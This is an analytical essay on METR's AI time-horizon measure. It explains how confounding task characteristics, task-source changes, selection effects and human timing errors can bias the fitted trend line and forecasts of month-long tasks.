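# Task length and other task characteristics in AI time-horizon trends

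## Measuring AI progress by the human time a task takes

An AI model's time horizon measures its ability in human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks (the task suite), give a model the same tasks, and work out the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), published that month, reported that the time horizon of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, the time horizons lie close to a straight line. Many people now use that line to judge how fast AI is progressing and to guess where it will be in a few years.

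One task asks which of four files probably holds a password, and one of the files is named credentials.txt. People answer in a few seconds. Another task takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, described it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The engineer has to repair a neural network's embeddings (the numbers through which it represents its input) after somebody has scrambled them in an unknown way.

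The repair takes people thousands of times as long as the password question, but the two tasks also differ in almost every other way. The password question has one step, four possible answers and no need for tools. The repair requires experiments on a computer, some intuition for how neural networks work internally, and a final score as good as the experts' average. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answers the password question correctly. If a model can answer that question but can't do the repair, the repair's length is only one possible reason.

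A task characteristic is any property of a task other than its human time, such as its subject or how it is scored. A characteristic is a confound if it changes along with human time and also affects whether models succeed. In a 2026 technical note, METR pointed out that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and that they vary in topic and untidiness as well as length, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results.

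### From timed people to a time horizon

The times come from baseliners, professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the human time is one hour. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the 169 tasks whose time sources they tabulated.

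A task that defeats an expert is presumably hard, but Rein defended leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people fail for many reasons that have little to do with the task. They may have the wrong specialism, get bored, or give up early in the hope of earning a bonus on an easier task. A successful attempt at least shows how long somebody took.

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics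 problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that human time doesn't reflect how many people can do a task. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for those who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, because other benchmarks already measure it, and to get closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires. That aim is reasonable, but it means that human time doesn't capture the need for rare knowledge, which could be more common among long tasks than short ones.

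The original suite combined 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from about a minute to about 30 hours. Its purpose is to test skills that somebody might pay for.
- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, all rated at eight hours. It compares models with human experts on hard research work, and the scrambled embeddings come from it.
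- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step questions that take people between one and 30 seconds, including the one about the password. METR wrote it to fill the gap below one minute.

METR added SWAA last, after fitting a trend to models from 2023 and 2024 alone and getting very wide margins of error. To extend the trend back to 2019, it needed tasks that the older models could sometimes do, and those models failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. The early part of the trend therefore depends on SWAA.

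Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance. They then fit a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the human time the task takes. Each model has its own fitted values for the 50% time horizon, *h*, and the steepness, *b*, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, whatever the steepness.

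Suppose a model has *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 0.8. For a 15-minute task, *t*/*h* is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 0.8 is about 0.33, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.33, or 75%. For a one-hour task it is 50%. For a four-hour task, 4 to the power 0.8 is about 3.03, so the chance is 25%. The formula makes the strong assumption that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, here about 1.74, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

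The same curve yields horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), which is a little under 11 minutes for this model. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about that size in real models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

Because one curve covers tasks of all lengths, results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones, sometimes in a surprising direction. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures. So if short tasks differ in kind from long ones, that difference can affect a model's horizon even when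 the model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so factors other than length determined most of the outcomes in that range.

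### The success curve and the calendar trend

These data show two regularities that readers tend to confuse. Within a single model, the success rate falls as the logarithm of human time rises (the success curve). Across models, the logarithm of the time horizon rises with the release date (the calendar trend). Either could exist without the other. Every model might have a clean success curve while horizons varied erratically from one release to the next, or horizons might climb steadily even if human time only roughly predicted which tasks each model fails.

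The evidence for the success curve in 2025 was fairly good. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all their models and compared them with log human time, a straight line explained about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. They also saw a jump in success rates at around one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins.

For the calendar trend, they fitted a line to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The doubling time for the horizon of the best models was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The last model on the line was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of roughly an hour. These figures are now out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were progressing fast in the skills that AI research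 and development needs, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

The worry about task characteristics is different for each regularity. For the success curve, a critic may accept that success falls as human time rises, but attribute the fall to the vaguer goals, rarer knowledge or stricter scoring that come with longer tasks, rather than to length itself. The calendar trend could hold even if this critic is right, because newer models would still be passing tasks that older ones failed.

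The scale may also be uneven. If the kind of task changes as tasks get longer, a tenfold rise in horizon could reflect a small gain in ability at one point on the scale and a large gain at another. The pace of the trend over time would then depend partly on which tasks METR happened to have at each length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found some unevenness of this kind, with AI difficulty (how hard tasks are for models, judged by which models succeed) hardly changing between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

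If all the human times were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and on a logarithmic scale the whole trend line would move up without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this view. In that reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under variations that could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that grow or shrink with task length are a greater concern because they can change the slope.

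### Three claims that rest on the line

The most modest claim is that models have made rapid progress on this suite. This claim doesn't require a theory of why models fail, but it assumes that the suite stays roughly the same between measurements, because a horizon is always specific to a particular set of tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for better tasks (METR, 2026).

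A bolder claim is that length itself causes failure, so that a model with a one-hour horizon would start to fail at a task it can do if the task were made longer and nothing else changed. People often assume this without arguing for it. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, to GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, and concluded that GPT-5 could handle tasks 5,400 times "harder". That figure is the ratio of the two human times. Reading it as a ratio of difficulty assumes that length is the only important difference between a two-second question and a three-hour project. Experiments that lengthen a single task can test this assumption, but the original results can't, because their long tasks are not longer versions of the short ones.

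Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks much longer than any in the suite, forecasting a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Understanding AI extended it in the same way and forecast month-long tasks in 2028. Rein was more cautious, noting that the money and computing power going into training may also have grown exponentially, in which case a shortage of either could slow the trend.

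Forecasts can at least be checked against new data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used the long-run trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounted that by March METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the forecast looked much too low.

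So the old trend was too cautious. But Cotra's test compared new models on the same suite, which at that time had no task longer than 30 hours. A month-long project may well involve colleagues, shifting goals and results that no program can score. The forecast for such projects depends on how much those characteristics affect models' performance, and a good record on tasks without them is only indirect evidence.

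## How a second task characteristic can alter a trend line and leave it straight

Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analysis leaves out a confound, so its estimate for the included variable combines the effects of both. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. In a time-horizon study, human time is the included variable, and almost any other task characteristic could be the omitted one.

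### What a suite measures when long tasks differ in another way

Suppose a task's AI difficulty *D* depends on two things:

$$D = a\log_2 t + bz$$

Here *t* is human time and *z* is one other characteristic, such as the number of requirements missing from the instructions. Each doubling of human time adds *a* to the difficulty, and each missing requirement adds *b*. Suppose also that longer tasks in the suite tend to have more missing requirements, so that *z* rises by *c* whenever human time doubles. Moving from a typical one-hour task to a typical two-hour task then adds *a* for the length and *bc* for the extra requirements:

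$$D = (a + bc)\log_2 t + \text{constant}$$

An analyst who has only the human times and the results can estimate *a* + *bc*, but not *a* alone. This is true even if *z* doesn't track length exactly. If some long tasks have complete instructions, *c* is the average rise in *z* with length, and those tasks appear as scatter around the trend line.

A model has a 50% chance on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. If the ability of the best models grows by *g* a month, the logarithm of the horizon grows by *g*/(*a* + *bc*) a month, and so:

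$$\text{doubling time in months} = \frac{a + bc}{g}$$

The trend line is straight whenever this ratio stays constant. Its slope supplies one number, which can't determine *a*, *bc* and *g* separately.

A characteristic that is equally strong at every task length only adds to the constant, so it doesn't change the doubling time, just as a uniform error in the human times doesn't. Poor vision may have this kind of effect. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the 2025 paper, wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. With *a* = 1, that gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 extra units of difficulty. But Rein recalled on AXRP that the doubling time for visual computer use was "kind of similar".

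Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, arrived at a sum of the same form by modelling the risk of a fatal error. Suppose the risk a model has accumulated after *s* steps of an *n*-step task is proportional to *s*^*k* × *n*^*β*. The exponent *k* describes how errors build up as the model works through the task, and *β* describes how much harder every step becomes as the whole task gets longer. Most benchmarks record only whether the model finished, so *s* = *n* and the risk is proportional to *n*^(*k* + *β*). The results therefore give only the sum *k* + *β*, a point Zhao credits to an anonymous conference submission. Zhao also proved more generally that if results recorded at the end of tasks are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of those results can show that the assumption is false.

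The problem remains with a more flexible curve. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen modeled AI difficulty as a smooth function of log human time, plus an effect for each task family and a residual for each task. The function will absorb whatever part of *bz* varies with length, so it too describes *a* + *bc*. Its advantage is that it lets *a* + *bc* change along the scale.

### Four trend lines from the same rate of progress

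Let *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *g* = 1/4, so that the best models gain one unit of ability every four months. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios matter.

If *z* is the same at every length, the doubling time is 1 ÷ 1/4, or four months.

If *z* adds 0.5 for each doubling of human time, each doubling requires 1.5 units of ability and takes six months, but the line is just as straight. Someone who thought the line measured length alone would conclude that models need six months to handle a task twice as long, when four would be enough if nothing else about the task changed.

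Now suppose *z* adds two units only once, at the length where the tasks start coming from a different source. The horizon rises to that length, stays there for 2 ÷ 1/4 = 8 months, and then goes back to doubling every four months. On a real plot, with few models and a fitted curve that draws on tasks from both sources, a reader could easily mistake the stall for scatter around a slightly flatter line.

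In the last case, the difficulty that length alone adds per doubling of task length falls from one unit to 0.5 above one hour, while *z* begins to add 0.5. The total is still one unit, so the horizon still doubles every four months. On tasks that differed only in length, the doubling time would have fallen from four months to two.

Starting each case at a horizon of 15 minutes, with any change at one hour, gives these horizons:

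| Months | *z* fixed | *z* adds 0.5 per doubling | *z* adds 2 once | Length effect halves, *z* adds 0.5 | As previous column, but *z* fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 8 | 1 h | 38 min | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 16 | 4 h | 1 h 35 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h |
| 24 | 16 h | 4 h | 4 h | 16 h | 256 h |
| 32 | 64 h | 10 h | 16 h | 64 h | 4,096 h |

The "*z* fixed" column is identical to the one in which the length effect halves, but by month 32 the models in the halving case could handle tasks 64 times as long as the plot suggests, provided the tasks were no harder in other respects. Fithian and Nguyen's flexible curve could reveal the one-off jump but not the halved length effect, because the total difficulty per doubling never changes in that case. They warn that there is no prior reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between log human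 time and difficulty to hold for new, longer tasks, and that checks on a linear model would miss a departure from it.

Exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence, but near cancellation might not be, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, made this argument about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, the index could keep rising in a straight line. A real acceleration could likewise be hidden if each new benchmark covered a broader range. The index's statistical model can distinguish these possibilities only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. Time horizons are also imprecise enough to hide an imperfect cancellation. Kwa put the usual error at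 about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

A change in the source of tasks can also bend the line upward. Lewis noticed that raw scores began to rise faster around 2024, at about the point where models moved from SWAA to HCAST, and suggested that this change could explain the apparent acceleration. An HCAST task is roughly a chain of small steps, so it magnifies small differences between models. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps correctly rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore look faster on HCAST than on SWAA. This is plausible, but reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived at about the same time, so the timing fits either explanation.

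Long tasks can also be easier in some other respect. For instance, a model may get only one attempt at a one-step question, but be able to run its code and fix errors on a longer programming task. If such an advantage removes 0.25 units per doubling, the measured doubling time is 0.75 ÷ 1/4, or three months, and the line makes models' progress on length itself look faster than it is.

If the advantage took away a full unit per doubling, human time would no longer predict success, and a time horizon would be meaningless. Something like this may have happened on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Kwa reported that OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. He didn't know why. An offsetting characteristic could be responsible, or price could be a worse guide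 to hours than it seems.

### How researchers create a confound without intending to

Kwa acknowledged that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepted that selection bias is possible. This bias could arise because choosing tasks this way means selecting on total difficulty, which depends on more than one characteristic.

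Suppose the team wants its next batch to be three units harder than the last. It could make the tasks eight times as long, but long tasks are expensive to write and to time. Instead, it makes them four times as long, which adds two units, and adds the third another way, such as by requiring specialist knowledge. (On AXRP, Rein mentioned a task that involves finding two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. He thought it required more expertise and less of a long series of actions.) If the team does this for every batch, *z* rises by 0.5 per doubling of task length and the doubling time becomes six months, even though nobody intended longer tasks to need more expertise.

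Within a single batch, the same policy has the opposite effect. Suppose the team keeps only tasks with a difficulty of about 8, measuring *t* in minutes. A four-hour task gets nearly all of that from its length, so it qualifies only if *z* is close to zero, while a one-hour task gets about 6 from its length and qualifies only if *z* is about 2. Among the tasks that remain, *z* falls by one unit each time length doubles and human time predicts nothing, even if length and *z* were unrelated in the original pool. Joseph Berkson described this kind of selection bias in 1946, using hospital data. Two unrelated diseases can appear connected among hospital patients because either one can put a person in hospital.

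Dropping tasks that every model solves or that none solves is risky for the same reason, even though those tasks are of little use for telling which model is better. Zhao classed this filtering as Berkson's bias, a form of selection bias, and simulated its effect on METR's actual task lists. When the true value of 1/*k* was 1 or 0.5, estimates made with the filter were too high by 0.15 to 0.32. Without the filter, they were off by about 0.02 at most.

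A team's expectations can also affect which tasks it keeps. If an old model solves a four-hour task, the result looks like a mistake, perhaps due to a leaked answer or a loophole in the scoring, whereas a failure looks normal. A team that investigates only the surprises will tend to remove tasks that contradict the trend it expects, even though it may have a good reason for each removal. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many choices about data and analysis that researchers make as they go along. They showed that such choices, each defensible, can together make a false finding much more likely. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it pruned its suite to fit a line, but an honest team could do so without noticing.

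Practical constraints also tend to make the source and scoring of tasks change with their length. Rein said that GPT-2 "totally flops" in the set-up that later models use, where a model acts, sees the result and acts again, so METR had to test it differently. One reasonable method, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, works for multiple-choice questions but not for long tasks. For longer tasks, METR may have to abandon automatic scoring. Rein mentioned judgment by AI or by people as options, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, notes that success on realistic difficult tasks is often too complex to grade automatically. If grading became stricter at 20 hours, for example, the trend would stall there, while more lenient grading would make it jump.

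Zhao also worked out when mixing sources does not bias the repeated-run estimates. The sources must all have the same *k*, and either the mix must be the same at every length or the sources must all have the same success curve. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. In two worked examples with a true 1/*k* of 0.5, the estimates were 0.70 and 0.32.

Kwa argued that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, the doubling time is robust even to timing errors that depend on length. This is right for errors of limited size. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if the times for the longest tasks were too long by a factor of two, only one doubling would be spurious, and the doubling time would be wrong by about 8%. A one-off jump of two units would stretch 53 months of progress to 61, an error of 15%. But a wide range does not help if the characteristic keeps rising with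 task length. If it rises by 0.5 units per doubling, the doubling time is 50% too long whether the suite covers three doublings or thirteen.

The protection also disappears over short periods. Kwa relayed a point from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have estimated human times, so a systematic error in those estimates could mislead people about how much progress sped up in 2025. The horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released that year, which is about 2.3 doublings. If the human times were twice as long as they should be for the five-hour tasks but correct for the one-hour tasks, one of those doublings would come from the error.

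Comparing tasks within families removes some confounds. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) did this for eight models on 120 tasks from six families, measuring length by the number of actions in a reference solution. The analysis allowed each family its own average success rate, so differences between families couldn't be mistaken for an effect of length. Longer tasks still had lower success rates, but the paper cautions that this doesn't prove length causes failure. Within a family, tasks with more actions may also have vaguer instructions.

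### If real long tasks differ in the same ways

A good reply to all of this is that long tasks outside the suite also tend to be vaguer, to need rarer knowledge and to be harder to check. If *z* rises with length in real work just as it does in the suite, then *a* + *bc* is the number people need, and removing the influence of *z* would make the trend less useful. Scholl (2025) concedes in a skeptical essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, that a measure can be useful without capturing anything fundamental, provided it varies predictably with the thing people care about. One commenter on the essay compared the trend to scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size and training, and which are useful without a justification from first principles.

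The reply supports the claim that models have made rapid progress on this suite, although that claim hardly needs the support. It also allows a modest extension to other work in which the characteristics change with length at the same rate.

The reply doesn't support the claim that length itself causes failure. That claim is about *a*, which can remain unknown even if the correlation is entirely natural. A company whose model fails at eight-hour jobs might try splitting them into shorter ones if length is the cause, or writing fuller instructions if missing requirements are. Both explanations are compatible with the same trend line.

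The reply works for forecasts of month-long tasks only if *z* rises at the same rate in the suite as in real work, and continues to do so at lengths the suite doesn't reach. Suppose METR gives every task equally clear instructions, so that *z* is fixed and the measured doubling time is four months, while in real work *z* rises by 0.5 with each doubling of task length. Starting from one hour, the horizon after two years would be 64 hours on the suite but 16 hours on real work. So the better a suite isolates length, the less reliable it is for forecasting real projects, unless somebody also measures how the other characteristics change.

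Scholl thinks the mismatch is large. All the tasks in the suite have precise instructions and automatic checks, whereas many important problems are problems because nobody knows in advance what a solution looks like. Companies can also train models on anything a program can score, so models may be unusually good at these tasks. Kwa made much the same point about training. If that advantage were equally large at every task length, it would only move the line up. But long projects are probably harder to score automatically than short ones. If so, the advantage would shrink as real tasks get longer, and the doubling time measured on the suite would be too short.

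Collaboration is another difference. Kwa said that because no task in the suite requires a model to go back and forth with a person, there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. The reply is reasonable for software jobs of a few hours with clear goals, which the suite resembles, but for a month-long project it assumes a similarity that nobody has measured.

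## What changes between short and long tasks in the suites in use

METR's suite changes most abruptly at about one minute of human time, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. The change of source brings other changes with it, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes most of them in its appendices:

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
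| Answer | A choice from a list, a word of code or a sum | The result of work on a computer | The best score possible on a research problem |
| Model's set-up | A prompt with worked examples | An agent that can run code | An agent that can run code |
| Baseliners | METR staff | Outside contractors | Outside contractors |
| Pass mark | The right answer | A target score for each task | The experts' average score |
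| Availability | Unpublished | Varies by task | Public problems, zipped solutions |

### The break at one minute

SWAA has five task families. Three consist of multiple-choice questions about which file to open, which team should look into an alert, or how to handle a request. The other two require a single word of code or the answer to simple arithmetic. One three-second question is which of four files is a shell script, and only one of the names ends in .sh. A model that picks at random gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, but METR's success curve gives a model with no ability a success rate of zero. According to Kwa and colleagues, this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those models are at the start of the trend.

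On tasks longer than one minute, the model has to work as an agent, running commands until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. METR used a more elaborate program for OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools. At each step o1 proposed six commands and rated them, and the program ran the highest-rated one. GPT-2 couldn't attempt these tasks because it can't read enough text at once. METR gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on them. That is a safe assumption, but it means GPT-2's two-second horizon comes entirely from SWAA.

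The suite also has few tasks for measuring progress between 15 seconds and four minutes. METR concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds when it wrote SWAA, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. The gap between them spans four doublings of task length, which is more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling.

Kwa argued in the note for METR that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the trend would be much the same. A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later with a horizon of 59 minutes, gives a doubling time of 5.6 months if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and 7.1 months if it is three seconds. The fitted line would move less because it also uses other models. Kwa's argument therefore holds for the broad trend, but not for small differences in the doubling time.

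### From one minute to a day

A one-minute HCAST task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write code for graphics processors that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Kwa and colleagues consider tasks to become useful as separate pieces of work at around one hour, and an eight-hour task to be a valuable software project.

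The longer tasks take more steps and also call for knowledge that fewer programmers have. The baseliners' results are consistent with this. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks (95%), but in only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (51%). When Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying the baseliners for up to eight hours. Rare knowledge probably becomes more important as tasks get longer, but how much more can't be determined from the failure rates, because people also fail for the unrelated reasons that Rein gave.

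Some lengths have so few tasks that their subject mix is hard to describe. Of the original suite's 170 tasks, 66 were up to 30 seconds long, 14 were between one and four hours, and 14 were eight hours or more. HCAST's two- and three-hour tasks are mostly machine-learning engineering problems and cybersecurity contests in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five during 2025, so much of the progress people followed that year depended on the 14 tasks between one and four hours.

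Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, and in none at tasks of two to four hours. The second group had six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. One critic suspected that Anthropic, the model's developer, had avoided training it in hacking. If this guess is right, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflects the subject of those six tasks.

The mix of long tasks has also changed. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. In the original suite, half of the tasks that long came from RE-Bench. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, so RE-Bench now supplies at most seven of the 31. Models tested on the 2026 suite have therefore faced a different set of long tasks from models tested in 2025.

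Even the count of 228 overstates the number of distinct tasks, since many resemble each other. They belong to about 80 families, which contain between one and 20 tasks each, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). One family consists of creating crosswords of various sizes. METR reduces the weight of large families, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

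HCAST and RE-Bench set the pass marks for their long tasks differently. On an HCAST task, the model has to reach the same target score as the human baseliners, and the human time is how long the successful ones took. RE-Bench gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Roughly half of the experts would therefore fail a RE-Bench task in the time METR lists for it, whereas everyone whose time counts toward an HCAST task passed it. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues think may have raised the human scores. For both reasons, RE-Bench may be stricter than HCAST at eight hours.

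Some tasks or their solutions are available online, where a model could learn them in training. METR hasn't published SWAA, and it keeps the RE-Bench solutions in zip files to stop programs from collecting them. HCAST tasks vary in privacy. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* lists four levels, from tasks that only METR has seen to tasks whose solutions are public and easy to memorize. Only 32 of the original suite's HCAST tasks were at the most private level. When the contributor repeated the analysis with those tasks and SWAA, the forecast date for month-long tasks moved back by about half a year. A member of METR's team ran a similar analysis and found a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the original seven.

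Leaked answers therefore don't seem to explain the long-run trend, but there are too few private tasks to draw strong conclusions about the recent trend. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, the METR author's 80% interval for the arrival of month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. A company could also gain an advantage without the exact tasks, because METR has published descriptions of HCAST's contents and anyone can train a model on similar problems.

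Some other characteristics hardly vary with length, so they can't explain why success falls as tasks get longer within the suite. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no collaboration, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks longer than a minute for messiness, which does vary.

### How METR times people on short and long tasks

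METR's staff answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app whose clock ran only while they read a question and chose an answer. On HCAST, the clock also covers reading the instructions and finding out how to submit a solution. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these steps took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. A task listed at ten minutes might therefore contain anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of real work. This may partly explain why Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, though nobody seems to have tested it.

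Learning an unfamiliar project has a similar effect. METR's maintainers fixed three issues in their own code in five minutes each, and a fourth in 20 minutes. Contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes over the first three and 113 minutes over the fourth. The fourth issue took the maintainers four times as long as each of the others, but it took the contractors at most 1.6 times as long, presumably because they spent most of their time getting to know the code. Four issues are very few, and the contractor's solution to the fourth still needed changes, but the example shows how the choice of baseliner can change the ratios between task lengths as well as the lengths themselves.

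METR's pay scheme for HCAST baseliners starts to affect time estimates on longer tasks. Baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners, which gave them a reason to abandon a task that was going slowly. Most attempts also stopped at around eight hours. Since METR averages only the successful attempts, a long task can look much shorter than it is.

The contributor's *Notes* illustrate this with two imaginary tasks. One takes people between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100, with all times equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, and METR's method gives about four hours for each. Without the cut-off, it would give just under five hours for the first task and about 38 for the second. The example is extreme, because only about 7% of attempts at the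 second task would succeed and METR would probably have to estimate its length instead. But Kwa and colleagues accept that the bias is real and worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. They conclude that they may have underestimated the pace of progress.

METR has no measured time for most of the longest tasks. It timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and on 5 of the 31 in the January 2026 suite. Fithian and Nguyen report that an expert's estimate replaces a measured time for 29% of all tasks, or about 66. That works out to 26 of the 31 longest tasks and about 40 of the other 197.

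These estimates draw on informal test runs and the measured times of similar tasks. No baseliner completed the task discussed in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, so the main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester whom the task's contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor was honest and trusts the tester, but remains uneasy about a payment scheme that rewards exaggeration. METR's data list the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one figure must be wrong. If the hard version does take 10 hours, the figure for the easy one is too high by a factor of at least 1.8.

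### How far timing errors could distort the trend

The measured times of long tasks are probably too short, while some of the estimated times may be too long. A twofold error in the times of the longest tasks changes the long-run doubling time by only about 8%, but it can seriously distort a trend measured over a year or two.

Suppose the best models' measured horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour tasks are listed correctly but the tasks listed at eight hours really take four, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months. If the tasks listed at eight hours really take 16, it doubled four times, or once every three months.

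The contributor left out all the tasks with estimated lengths and was surprised that the forecast barely changed. One possible reason was that most of those tasks were too hard for any model at the time, so their exact lengths made little difference. The contributor warned that this might not last. Cotra reported that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. The estimated lengths of such tasks now directly affect the horizons of the best models.

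SWE-bench Verified, another suite, may show what happens when timing errors vary with task length. It consists of real issues from large open-source projects, and its human times are annotators' guesses at how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR had contractors attempt some of these issues and found that the annotators had underestimated the easiest ones the most. This makes weaker models' horizons too short, so progress looks faster than it was. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, against 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They offer the timing error as a possible explanation but haven't shown that it accounts for the whole difference.

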